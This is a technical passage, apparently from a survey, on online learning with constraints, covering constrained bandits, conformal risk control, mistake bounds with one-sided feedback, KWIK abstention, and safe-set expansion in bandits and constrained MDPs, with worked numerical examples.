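The 2022 algorithm has two phases. In the play phase, it maximises reward minus a weighted penalty for violations, and a second learning algorithm adjusts the weight. When the total violation is so large that the remaining rounds are only just enough to offset it, the algorithm switches to the recovery phase and ignores reward for the rest of the run. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a known margin of 0.5, the switching rule uses a recovery rate of 0.25 per round. The algorithm can therefore be 1,250 over the limit at halfway, plus an allowance of order √T, and still keep playing for reward. The total violation is small by the end, but the budget violation during the run can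 be proportional to T.

This suits an advertiser with a fixed campaign budget, one of the paper's applications. If the budget averages 0.2 per auction and a bid can cost up to 1, bidding nothing saves 0.2 and the worst overspend is 0.8. The guaranteed share of the reward is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%.

### Why no learner can guarantee more

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share while keeping terminal violation sublinear. Their proof uses two versions of a game that are identical for the first half. Here they are with 1,000 rounds and ρ = 0.5:

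| | First 500 rounds | Last 500, version A | Last 500, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | reward 1, constraint value 1 | reward 0, constraint value −1 | reward 1, constraint value 1 |
| Safe action | reward 0, constraint value −0.5 | reward 0, constraint value −0.5 | reward 0, constraint value just below 0 |

In version B, the learner can't offset a violation in the second half, so it must reach halfway with a total close to zero. It can play the risky action only about 167 times in the first half and must play the safe action the other 333 times. It can't tell the versions apart until halfway, so it also plays the risky action about 167 times in version A, where no later round gives any reward. It therefore earns about a third of the 500 it would have earned in version A by always playing the risky action, which would also have met the rule on average.

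The proof relies partly on the learner not knowing how large the safe action's margin will be later. If the learner knew that the margin would stay at 0.5, it could play the risky action 333 times in the first half, finish that half 250 over the limit, and make up the excess in the second. An adversary can remove this advantage by dividing the run into many phases, each with far higher rewards than the last. The learner must then save most of its allowance for phases that may never happen, and its guaranteed share of the best unconstrained reward falls back towards a third.

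### Seeing only the outcome of the chosen action

An agent often sees only the reward for the action it took and whether that action broke the rule. This is called *bandit feedback*, and it means the agent has to try an action to learn anything about that action.

Another difficulty with the 2022 method is that the learner must start with a lower bound on ρ. It can estimate one from about √T early rounds when the rules are random, but not when they are adversarial, because the margin may be large at first and shrink later.

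Bernasconi and colleagues remove this requirement. They first show why two ordinary regret-minimising algorithms, one choosing actions and the other choosing the penalty weight, may not be enough. Suppose there are three actions and 900 rounds. The first action is safe, with a reward of 0 and a constraint value of −ρ in every round. The second gives a reward of 1 in the first 300 rounds, and the third gives a reward of 1 in the next 300. Neither violates the constraint in those 600 rounds, but in the last 300 both give no reward and violate it by ρ.

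A learner that switches between the two actions at the right moment scores 600 by round 600, twice as much as any fixed action. If the penalty weight then rises to 1/ρ, each further breach subtracts 1 from the learner's score, while each safe action would add 1. A learner that keeps breaching ends with 600 − 300 = 300, the same as the safe action would have scored over the whole run. It has no regret, even though it broke the rule in a third of all rounds.

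The solution requires both algorithms to have low regret over every stretch of rounds. Good early performance then can't offset poor performance in the last 300 rounds, and the penalty weight stays bounded even if the learner doesn't know ρ.

Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024), in *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*, applied the same idea to advertisers who need a minimum return on their spending. Their method needs a safe policy to exist only often enough, rather than a safe action in every round. Assuming a safe action in every round is unrealistic here, because a bid that safely meets the return target in every auction exists only if the advertiser always values the advertising slot more than every rival does.

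A simpler algorithm drops the penalty weights. In *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) have the learner estimate each action's constraint value from past outcomes and choose only mixes of actions that satisfy the constraints under those estimates. A plain average works well if the rules come from a fixed distribution, but responds too slowly if they change. The learner therefore starts with a plain average and gives recent outcomes more weight once its total violation passes a threshold. Under adversarial rules, the permitted mixes always include one that plays any given strategy with probability ρ/(1+ρ) and the safe action otherwise, which gives the familiar ρ/(1+ρ) share of the reward.

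The violation bound is of order √T but has large constants. With ten actions, one rule and 99% confidence, it is just over a million after a million rounds, which doesn't rule out the maximum violation in every round. After 100 million rounds, it limits the average violation to 0.12 per round.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to constrained Markov decision processes, in which each action also affects the situation the agent faces next. The agent plays many episodes of several steps, and the rules apply to the total cost of each episode. If the rules are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regret and violation are both of order √T, even if no policy obeys the rules with room to spare. The bound on violation is for hard violation, computed on expected values.

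Under adversarial rules, the learner can still keep terminal violation at order √T even without a margin. The reward guarantee is again a share of ρ/(1+ρ), so it guarantees nothing when ρ is 0. The definition of ρ is also stricter here, because it requires a policy that leaves a margin of ρ at every step, in every situation it might reach.

### Rules that drift

These competitive ratios don't improve when the rules are nearly stable. If a single round departs from an otherwise fixed distribution, the guarantee for random rules no longer applies and only a share of the reward is guaranteed. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) replaces this sudden drop with a bound that weakens gradually as the rules drift.

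They measure drift by finding the one fixed rule that is closest to the actual sequence. In each round they add up, over all actions, the gap between the action's expected constraint value and its value under the fixed rule. The sum of these gaps over the whole run is C. (If there are several rules, they use the largest sum.)

For example, suppose one of two actions always has a value of −0.5, while the other has a value of −0.2 in 9,900 rounds and 0.8 in the remaining 100. The closest fixed rule gives the second action −0.2, so C is 100 × 1 = 100, whether the 100 exceptions are consecutive or spread out. C can be large even when the rule changes slowly. If the second action's value instead rises steadily from −0.25 to 0.25 over 10,000 rounds, it barely changes from one round to the next, but C is 1,250.

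When the learner sees the whole rule after acting, regret against the full average-feasible benchmark and hard violation are both of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms. Hard violation is again computed on expected values. The expectation is partly over the learner's own random choice, so a mix of actions that breaks the rule half the time and leaves equal slack the other half counts as obeying it.

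The proof uses the same mixing argument, with a weight that changes over time. After t rounds, drift can make the benchmark look as if it breaks the rule by up to about 2C/t. Mixing in some of the safe action brings it back inside the estimated permitted set, and the benchmark's weight in the mix can be

ρ / (ρ + 2C/t).

With ρ = 0.5 and C = 100, this weight is 50% after 400 rounds and 96% after 10,000. The reward lost in round t is at most 2C/(ρt), so the total loss over T rounds is at most of order (C/ρ) log T.

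Bandit feedback on the rules makes drift more harmful. If the learner has tried an action only 50 times and ten of those rounds were exceptions, a fifth of its evidence about that action is misleading, even if exceptions are rare overall. The learner therefore begins by trying every action about T^β times, for a β it chooses in advance. Its regret is then of order √T + T^β + C·T^(1−β), and its violation is of order √T + T^β + C.

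With 10,000 rounds and C = 100, choosing β = 1/2 gives a regret bound of about 10,000, ignoring constants, which guarantees nothing. Raising β to 3/4 reduces the regret bound to about 2,000 but increases the violation bound from about 300 to about 1,200. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some such trade-off is unavoidable with bandit feedback, but they have not proved it.

If C grows in proportion to T, these bounds are all vacuous. This is consistent with the 2009 theorem, since Nature's strategy there alternates between two very different rules for equal lengths of time.

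### Benchmarks that balance over a window

Liakopoulos and colleagues restrict the benchmark instead. It must satisfy the rule on average over every run of K consecutive rounds. With K = 1 this is the always-feasible benchmark, and with K = T it is the average-feasible one. The four limits of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 give:

| Window K | Best fixed share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
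| 4 | 0.55 |

They prove that terminal violation and regret against this benchmark can both be sublinear if K grows more slowly than T. In the 200-round example from 2009, the window benchmark allows always playing row 1 only if K is 200.

A short window helps because the learner's weight on the rule can't change much within it, so the rounds in it count almost equally. Suppose the weight changes by at most 1/√T per round. Within a window of K rounds it changes by at most K/√T, so the weighted sum over the window is at most K²/√T. There are T/K windows, so the total is at most K√T. With T = 10,000, this bound is 1,000 for K = 10 but 10,000 for K = 100, which equals the number of rounds in the run. A weight that changes more slowly allows longer windows, but the learner then reacts more slowly to its breaches.

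This benchmark suits limits that people already check over fixed periods, such as a weekly quota. It is still a weak standard if the limit is unusually strict for one whole week.

### Fixing the rate of violations

An operator might accept a rule-breaking rate of, say, 5% and want a guarantee that the agent won't exceed it for long. Methods from *conformal prediction*, a branch of statistics that attaches error rates to forecasts, can provide this guarantee for any sequence of events, but they don't bound regret.

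The basic method is in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Gibbs and Candès (2021). In each round, a forecaster gives a range for an unknown number and then learns whether the number fell inside. Let err_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If α is the target miss rate, the forecaster adjusts a setting α_t after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

A lower α_t means a wider range. With the paper's values of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

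Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

This holds for any data, so we only need to bound how far α_t can move. When α_t is below 0, the range includes every possible number, so the forecaster can't miss and α_t rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ. If α_t starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the run.

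The setting can't rise above 1 + γ either, because above 1 the range is empty and the forecaster always misses. The miss rate therefore approaches 10% from below as well as from above, so even a forecaster that could avoid every miss will narrow its range until it misses a tenth of the time.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and it stayed close to its 90% target in every case. A version with a fixed setting fell far short for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The guarantee alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because a forecaster that gives an unlimited range nine times and an empty one the tenth also misses exactly 10% of the time.

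Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to actions. The agent has a setting λ_t, with higher values for bolder behaviour, and a target ε for its average loss. After each round it observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, which could simply be 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and sets

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

The agent needs no convexity, no model of the rules and no information about actions it didn't take. It does need a safe setting λ_safe. If it stays at or below that setting for K rounds in a row, its average loss over those rounds must be at most ε. The delay matters for a robot that can't stop at once. The average loss after t rounds is then at most

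ε + [(λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

In the shared resource, λ can be the share itself, and a share of 0 is safe with K = 1. If the agent starts at 0.5 with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds its 5% allowance by at most 51 breaches, for a maximum of 551 in 10,000 rounds. Unlike the bounds on hard violation, this one limits the number of breaches regardless of their size. Setting ε to 0 would limit the agent to 51 breaches in total, but its share could then never rise again after a strict period.

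Without a safe setting, the guarantee fails. The coin-tossing operator either caps the share at 0.4 or requires at least 0.6, so every share breaks the rule at least half the time on average. As a result, λ falls without limit and the breaches continue. A forecaster can always fall back on an unlimited range, but Lekeufack and colleagues note that for decisions in general, establishing that a safe option exists requires domain knowledge.

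The test used a simulated robot crossing a busy area, with recorded movements of pedestrians. The setting controlled how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The robot avoided collisions when η was large enough, but when η was close to zero it adapted too slowly and collided with people. Because the target is an average, a robot could meet it while spending half its time four metres away and the other half touching someone.

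### Which guarantee suits which rule

The choice depends mainly on whether later restraint repairs earlier harm, how stable the rule is, and whether a safe fallback exists.

| Guarantee | Suitable rules | Where it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Share ρ/(1+ρ) of the reward | Budgets where later savings make up for overspending and doing nothing is allowed | The margin ρ is close to 0, or any action would earn the promised share |
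| Regret and violation of order √T + C | A mostly stable rule with occasional exceptions | Total drift grows in proportion to T |
| Benchmark feasible over K rounds | Quotas that must balance within a day or a week | K is proportional to T, or no fixed action balances within K rounds |
| Fixed violation rate | Frequent breaches of similar, tolerable harm | No setting is safe, or even one breach is unacceptable |

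## A hidden rule that never changes

In most of the results so far, the rule could change from round to round. If one rule holds for the whole run but the learner doesn't know it, every report stays true and the 2009 theorem does not apply. An adversary can still force mistakes. The number of mistakes depends on which rules the learner considers possible and on what it learns when it refuses to act.

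### Counting mistakes

The simplest rules permit some requests and forbid the rest. Suppose an agent receives a series of requests under a fixed rule of this kind. For each request, the agent either acts or refuses, and then learns whether that was right. Acting on a forbidden request is a breach, and refusing a permitted one is a needless refusal.

In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) measured learning of this kind by the number of mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary chooses the requests and their order, and the learner knows only that the rule belongs to a certain class. The *optimal mistake bound* of the class is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in its worst case.

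If there are finitely many candidate rules, the learner can use the halving algorithm. It keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far and follows the majority of them. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, since halving 1,024 ten times leaves a single rule. In general, the bound is log₂ of the number of rules. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, because an adversary can repeat an easy request a million times before presenting one that the learner can't judge.

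Some classes of rules can be learned with far fewer mistakes than this bound allows. If the rule permits exactly one of 1,024 kinds of request, the majority vote is to refuse until the permitted kind turns up. The learner wrongly refuses that request, which is its only mistake, and then knows the rule.

Littlestone found the exact value by working out how many times an adversary can contradict the learner. The adversary needs a request on which the remaining rules disagree, so that it can call either answer wrong. To continue, it needs another such request for the rules that are left, whichever answer it rejected. The largest number of steps it can guarantee is the optimal mistake bound, which later papers call the *Littlestone dimension*.

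This number can be infinite even for very simple rules. Suppose each request asks for a share x between 0 and 1, and the rule permits shares up to a hidden limit. The adversary first asks for 0.5. If the agent acts, the adversary replies that 0.5 is too much, which puts the limit in the lower half. If the agent refuses, the adversary replies that 0.5 was fine, which puts the limit in the upper half. The adversary then asks for the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. The agent is wrong every time, and some limit always fits all the answers.

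The breaches in this example quickly become tiny. Each is at most half the length of the interval that still contains the limit, so the tenth is smaller than 0.001 and their total can't exceed 1. As with the slowly falling limit, these breaches matter mainly to an operator who counts them. If the limit had to be one of 1,024 known values, the agent would make at most 10 mistakes.

### When refusing teaches nothing

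Unlike Littlestone's learner, which hears the right answer whether it acts or refuses, an agent that discovers the rule only by acting gets no answer after a refusal. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, studied this one-sided feedback. A taster decides whether to eat or discard each apple. Eating a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the taster learns whether an apple was rotten only by eating it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction for the messages it removes if nobody looks at them.

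One-sided feedback makes the class with a single permitted kind of request much harder to learn if the number of possible kinds is unlimited. Suppose an adversary sends 10,000 requests in 100 blocks of 100 identical requests. If the agent tries a block's request, the adversary forbids that kind, and the agent commits a breach. If the agent refuses the whole block, the adversary makes that kind the permitted one, and the agent has made 100 needless refusals. The agent therefore makes at least 100 mistakes over the run, compared with one under full feedback. Choosing at random can reduce this only by a constant factor.

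Helmbold and colleagues convert a learner designed for full feedback into one that copes with one-sided feedback. The agent follows the original learner's advice, but now and then it acts when the advice is to refuse. In the example it would act on a random 1% of the requests it would otherwise turn down. This causes about 100 breaches over the run, and the agent turns down the permitted kind about 100 times before it happens to try it. In general, if the original learner commits at most M₊ breaches and M₋ needless refusals, the expected number of mistakes over T requests is at most

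M₊ + 2√(M₋T).

Raman and colleagues proved that when the rule belongs to the class, the number of mistakes must stay constant, grow like √T or grow in proportion to T. Which rate applies depends on what they call the *effective width*, the smallest w for which a learner with full feedback can keep its needless refusals to at most w − 1 and its breaches below some fixed number, however long the run.

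| Class of rules | Effective width | Mistakes with one-sided feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds permitted except one | 1 | at most 1 |
| Exactly one kind permitted, out of infinitely many | 2 | order √T |
| Shares up to a hidden limit | infinite | order T |

Every finite class has an effective width of 1, so the learner eventually stops making mistakes. That width also means the learner can avoid all needless refusals, but it does so by acting whenever it is in doubt. With 1,024 candidate rules, an agent could act on every request that at least one remaining candidate permits. Each breach would eliminate at least one candidate, so there could be as many as 1,023 breaches. This is not an easy case for an operator who minds breaches much more than refusals, although it looks like one under the classification, which treats a breach and a needless refusal as equally bad.

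The agent doesn't have to randomise. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a deterministic method that makes on the order of √(L·T·log T) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. It also proves that for some classes, every deterministic learner must make that many.

Letting the agent choose the order of the requests helps much more. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all n requests in advance and decide which to take next. They suggest hiring as a practical case, since a company chooses which applicants to interview. With a hidden limit, the agent can start with the smallest share, work upwards until its first breach, and refuse everything larger, so it makes at most one mistake instead of n.

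Choosing the order doesn't help every class this much. Devale and colleagues found four possible rates: mistakes may stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow like √n up to logarithmic factors, or grow in proportion to n. The class with one permitted kind stays at about √n, because no order of requests helps locate the exception.

### Saying "I don't know"

A learner can avoid mistakes if it may decline to predict and still see the correct answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls this KWIK learning. The learner either predicts or says "I don't know", and sees the correct answer only in the second case. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be accurate to within ε. The measure of performance is the number of times the learner says "I don't know".

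Their general method for a finite class predicts only when all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the observed outcome eliminates at least one candidate, so with N candidates it says this at most N − 1 times. In their example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular always starts a fight unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also present, but the owner doesn't know who they are. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times and never predicts wrongly.

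A learner that may never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than a learner that guesses makes mistakes. For the class with exactly one permitted kind out of 1,024, Littlestone's learner makes a single mistake. A learner that may never be wrong can't predict a refusal for any untested kind, because that kind might be the permitted one. It may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out. Li and colleagues give a similar comparison for rules that hold only if several yes-or-no conditions are all met. With n possible conditions, a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

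Allowing even one mistake changes this dramatically. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and says "I don't know" at most (k+1)·N^(1/(k+1)) times. For N = 1,024 this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |

We can check the second row directly. The learner asks only if more than 32 candidates favour each answer, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question eliminates more than 32 candidates, so there are fewer than 32 such questions. If the majority is wrong, at most 32 candidates remain, and the learner can then ask whenever any two of them disagree.

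The learner needs to ask more questions when reports are noisy. In Li and colleagues' example of estimating the probability that a coin lands heads, the learner has to say "I don't know" about 185 times to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, whereas one exact report would be enough. For a linear rule with d unknown weights, the learner needs d questions if the reports are exact. If they are noisy, the known bound is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the allowed error.

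All of this depends on someone answering the questions, and on no harm being done while the learner waits.

### The first act can already be a breach

Without such a source of answers, the agent has to act in every round, and each act must obey the rule. Suppose the operator's fixed rule either caps the agent's share at 0.4 or requires at least 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which. Every share breaks at least one of these rules. However the agent chooses its share in round 1, even at random, it has at least a 50% chance of a breach under one of the two rules. It can obey the rule in every round from round 2 on, but no algorithm can guarantee a run without breaches.

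This is why Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume that the learner starts with a policy known to be safe. They cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no learner can achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every round, even in simple problems with a few actions and random rewards.

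If someone tells the agent in the example that a share of 0.3 is permitted, the agent has a safe first move. It can also conclude that the rule must be the cap, so any share up to 0.4 is safe. The actions that a learner knows to be permitted at the start are its *known safe set*. How useful this set is depends on how much its actions reveal about the others.

### Growing a safe set

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The losses may change adversarially, but the constraint function f* is fixed and belongs to a known class. After acting, the learner sees the full loss function and a noisy measurement of the constraint value for the action it took. It must satisfy the constraint in every round with high probability while keeping its regret low against the always-feasible benchmark.

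For example, suppose each unit of the shared resource draws an unknown amount of power w, so a share x draws wx, and this total must not exceed 0.2. The agent knows that w is between 0 and 1, so it can be sure at the start that any share up to 0.2 is safe. The true value of w is 0.4, which would permit a share of 0.5.

| What the agent knows about w | Certainly permitted | Possibly permitted |
|---|---|---|
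| Between 0 and 1 | up to 0.20 | up to 1 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | up to 0.40 | up to 0.67 |
| Between 0.35 and 0.45 | up to 0.44 | up to 0.57 |
| Exactly 0.4 | up to 0.50 | up to 0.50 |

If the reports of power use have a standard error of 0.1, an agent that takes a share of 0.2 for 100 rounds can estimate w to within about 0.1. It can then safely take 0.4. At this share, the same noise causes half as much error in the estimate, so another 100 rounds narrow it to within about 0.05. At a share of 0.2, that accuracy would have taken 400 rounds in total. A larger safe set thus lets the agent learn faster, which enlarges the safe set further.

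The general algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Keep every candidate rule that fits the reports so far well enough.
2. Form an *optimistic set* of actions that at least one remaining candidate permits, and a *pessimistic set* of actions that all of them permit.
3. Let an ordinary online learning algorithm, which has no safety rules of its own, recommend an action from the optimistic set.
4. Replace the recommendation with an action from the pessimistic set, and play that.

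The optimistic set contains every action that is really permitted, so the recommendations have low regret. The pessimistic set guarantees safety. For linear rules like the one on power, step 4 shrinks the recommended action towards zero until it is certainly permitted.

Sridharan and Yoo compare the reward the agent loses by scaling down with the information it gains. When w is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, the algorithm might recommend a share of 0.67, and the agent takes 0.4 instead, giving up 0.27 in reward. At 0.4, the power use predicted by the remaining candidates ranges from 0.12 to 0.20, a spread of 0.08. The agent therefore gives up about 3.3 units of reward per unit of spread. In this example the ratio cannot exceed 5, which is 1 divided by the power limit. The agent gives up a lot of reward only when the spread is large at the action it takes, and the report it then receives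 helps to narrow that spread.

This keeps regret low if the disagreements eventually run out. How long that takes depends on the *eluder dimension* of the class of rules. A new action is independent of earlier ones at accuracy ε if two candidate rules can differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some single accuracy coarser than ε.

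The eluder dimension is roughly the number of times an action can still surprise someone who knows the rule's values on all earlier actions. If 100 actions have unrelated constraint values, the dimension is 100. For a linear rule with d unknown weights, it is of order d·log(1/ε), no matter how many actions there are.

Let E(α) be the eluder dimension at accuracy α, let R be the total squared error in estimating the constraint values, and let κ be the largest ratio of lost reward to disagreement. Leaving aside a term of order √T for random choices, Sridharan and Yoo's bound is

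regret ≤ regret of the recommendations + κ·(αT + 20·R·E(α)/α),

for whichever α makes it smallest. For linear rules, R and E(α) are both of order d, ignoring logarithms, and κ is proportional to 1/b, where b is the radius of the initial safe set. Choosing α = d/√T gives regret of order (d/b)·√T, again ignoring logarithms, if the losses are linear too. The best earlier result for this problem was of order T^(2/3). The price of knowing less at the start appears in the factor 1/b, since halving the radius of the initial safe set doubles the bound.

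Sridharan and Yoo's general method comes with an explicit algorithm for linear losses and constraints. For other kinds of rules, they prove that suitable recommendation algorithms exist but do not construct them.

### When the safe set cannot grow

A small eluder dimension isn't enough to guarantee low regret. Suppose an agent sets a dial to a value x between −1 and 1, and the rule forbids one of the two directions. The constraint function is f·x, where the unknown f may be positive or negative, and the agent knows only that x = 0 is safe. At 0 the constraint value is 0 whatever f is, so the feedback there is pure noise and the agent can never safely leave 0. If x = 1 is permitted and earns 1 per round, the agent's regret after T rounds is T.

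A single report from any other position would start to reveal f, so the rule is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. An agent that only had to keep its total violation low could follow the recommendations from the optimistic set, since each violation is at most the amount by which the candidates disagree.

Sridharan and Yoo generalise the dial example to a lower bound. Suppose every action in a set of safe actions is worse than the best permitted action by at least c, and knowing the exact constraint values of all the actions in the set would not be enough to be sure that any other action is permitted. Any learner that must obey the rule with high probability can then never leave the set, so its regret is at least cT.

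They also prove a partial converse to their upper bound. If the reward lost by moving to the pessimistic set, averaged over a long run, keeps exceeding any fixed multiple of the disagreement, then such a trap exists and no safe learner can have sublinear regret. The converse holds only in the limit of long runs and for a fixed loss function, so it doesn't show how close the bounds are for any particular number of rounds.

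With a finite list of actions, an agent can easily get stuck on a safe action when a better one is permitted. Suppose action A is known to be safe and earns 0.5, while action B earns 1 but may not be permitted. If playing A gives no information about B, the agent must play A forever to be sure of staying safe, and it loses 0.5 per round if B is permitted. Sridharan and Yoo's guarantee for finite lists rules out this case by assuming that any two candidate rules differ noticeably on some action in the initial safe set. This strong assumption lets the agent identify the whole rule without leaving that set.

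### Safe bandits

In a *linear bandit*, the learner sees only a noisy loss for the action it chose, and the expected loss is a linear function of the action with unknown weights. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) adds a linear safety rule that depends on the same weights. The learner never observes the constraint value, but it can work out the rule from the losses. It also knows an upper limit on the size of the weights, which gives it a small set of actions that are safe for any weights within that limit.

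Their algorithm first tries random actions from this set, then plays the most promising action among those that are safe for every plausible choice of weights. If the best permitted action stays within the limit by a margin the learner knows, regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the bound rises to order T^(2/3), which over a million rounds is about 10,000 instead of 1,000.

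The difference comes from the time spent on testing. With enough slack, the learner can confirm that the best action is safe after a fixed amount of testing. Without slack, it always has to stop short of the limit by its margin of error, which is about 1/√n after n test rounds. Testing adds up to n to the total loss, and stopping short adds about T/√n over a run of T rounds. The total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

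A known safe action with little room to spare can make learning slow regardless of the algorithm. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves a lower bound for linear bandits in which the known action earns r out of a best possible 1 and has a margin m below the limit. For sufficiently long runs, the regret of any safe learner on some such problem is at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r)/(21m²).

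With a million rounds, ten dimensions and r = 0.5, the first term is 169. The second term is 2 for a margin of 0.1, 238 for a margin of 0.01 and 952 for a margin of 0.005. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T, so safe learning is impossible in the worst case.

The safety requirement can also apply to reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to test new web pages without ever falling more than 10% below the total revenue its current page would have earned. The simplest method is to use the current page until it has built up enough of a reserve to cover the worst losses from testing. If those losses could reach 1,000 and the current page earns 0.5 per round, 10% of which counts toward the reserve, this takes 20,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues instead alternate between building up a reserve and spending it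 on tests. The waiting time then adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and they prove that some added term is unavoidable. Their requirement is weaker than safety in every round because earlier earnings can offset later losses.

### Spending a safety margin

Stradi and colleagues study hard constraints in the multi-step setting of constrained Markov decision processes. Losses are adversarial, but costs come from a fixed distribution. The agent sees only the losses and costs along the path it takes. In each episode, its expected cost must stay within a fixed limit.

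The agent knows a baseline policy and its expected cost. It mixes this policy with a more promising one whose cost is still uncertain, and chooses the probabilities so that the constraint holds even under the most pessimistic estimate. For example, suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline costs 0.4 and the new policy might cost up to 0.9. If the agent runs the baseline 80% of the time, its expected cost is at most 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. If the baseline costs 0.49 instead, the agent can run the new policy in only about 2.4% of episodes. A small margin between the baseline's cost and the limit therefore makes learning slow, and the agent incurs the baseline's losses in the meantime.

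The known baseline has a margin d, and the safest possible policy has a margin ρ, which may be much larger than d. Stradi and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of order √T/d² for margins below 1. Their lower bound is of order √T/ρ, and it applies even to algorithms that allow some violation, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than √T.

In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, closed this gap. They first showed that the existing algorithm's regret is in fact of order √T/d. They then gave a new algorithm that uses the baseline to look for a policy with a larger margin, without breaking the constraint during the search. Once it has found a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, it uses that as its new baseline. Its regret is of order

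√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

and they proved that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithms and factors that don't involve T or the margins. For a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Original bound, √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| Improved analysis, √T/d | 100,000 |
| New algorithm, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,200 |

The original bound guarantees nothing in this case because it exceeds the number of episodes. The new bound is much smaller because the poor baseline now adds only 200, which is roughly the amount due to the search.

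A rough calculation explains why so many episodes are needed. After n trials of a new policy, the agent knows the policy's cost to within about 1/√n. It can then run the policy about once every 1 + 1/(d√n) episodes. Confirming a margin of ρ takes about 1/ρ² trials, so the total, including the waits between trials, is about 1/ρ² + 1/(dρ) episodes. The second term is larger, since d can't exceed ρ.

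Stradi and colleagues also study what happens when the agent knows less. Together with Zuo and Stradi's result, this gives three levels of prior knowledge, each with its own guarantee:

| What the agent knows at the start | Hard violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy obeys the constraints | sublinear | sublinear |
| Some policy obeys them with a margin ρ, but not which one | order 1/ρ⁴ | order √T/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴ |
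| A particular policy with a margin d | 0 | order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

In the second row, the agent breaks the constraints while it searches for a safe policy, but the total violation doesn't grow with T. Ignoring constants, it is about 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.1. Only the agent that starts with a particular safe policy can avoid violations entirely. The result in the first row requires no margin, so its regret bound doesn't contain the factor 1/ρ, which is unavoidable for any algorithm with much less violation. *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2023) similarly drops the known safe starting point for repeated games and allows sublinear hard violation.

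"Zero violation" has a weaker meaning in these decision processes than in Sridharan and Yoo's problem, where each action the agent takes must obey the rule. Here, as in the bounds for drifting rules, only the expected cost has to, so an agent using the 80% mix may still run a policy with an expected cost of 0.9. This weaker requirement is also why a do-nothing policy, which Stradi and colleagues consider commonly available, is so useful in their setting. It creates a margin that lets the agent try unknown policies, even if doing nothing reveals nothing about them. An agent that may not take a single forbidden action can't use a margin this way, and has to infer what else is safe from the actions it already knows.

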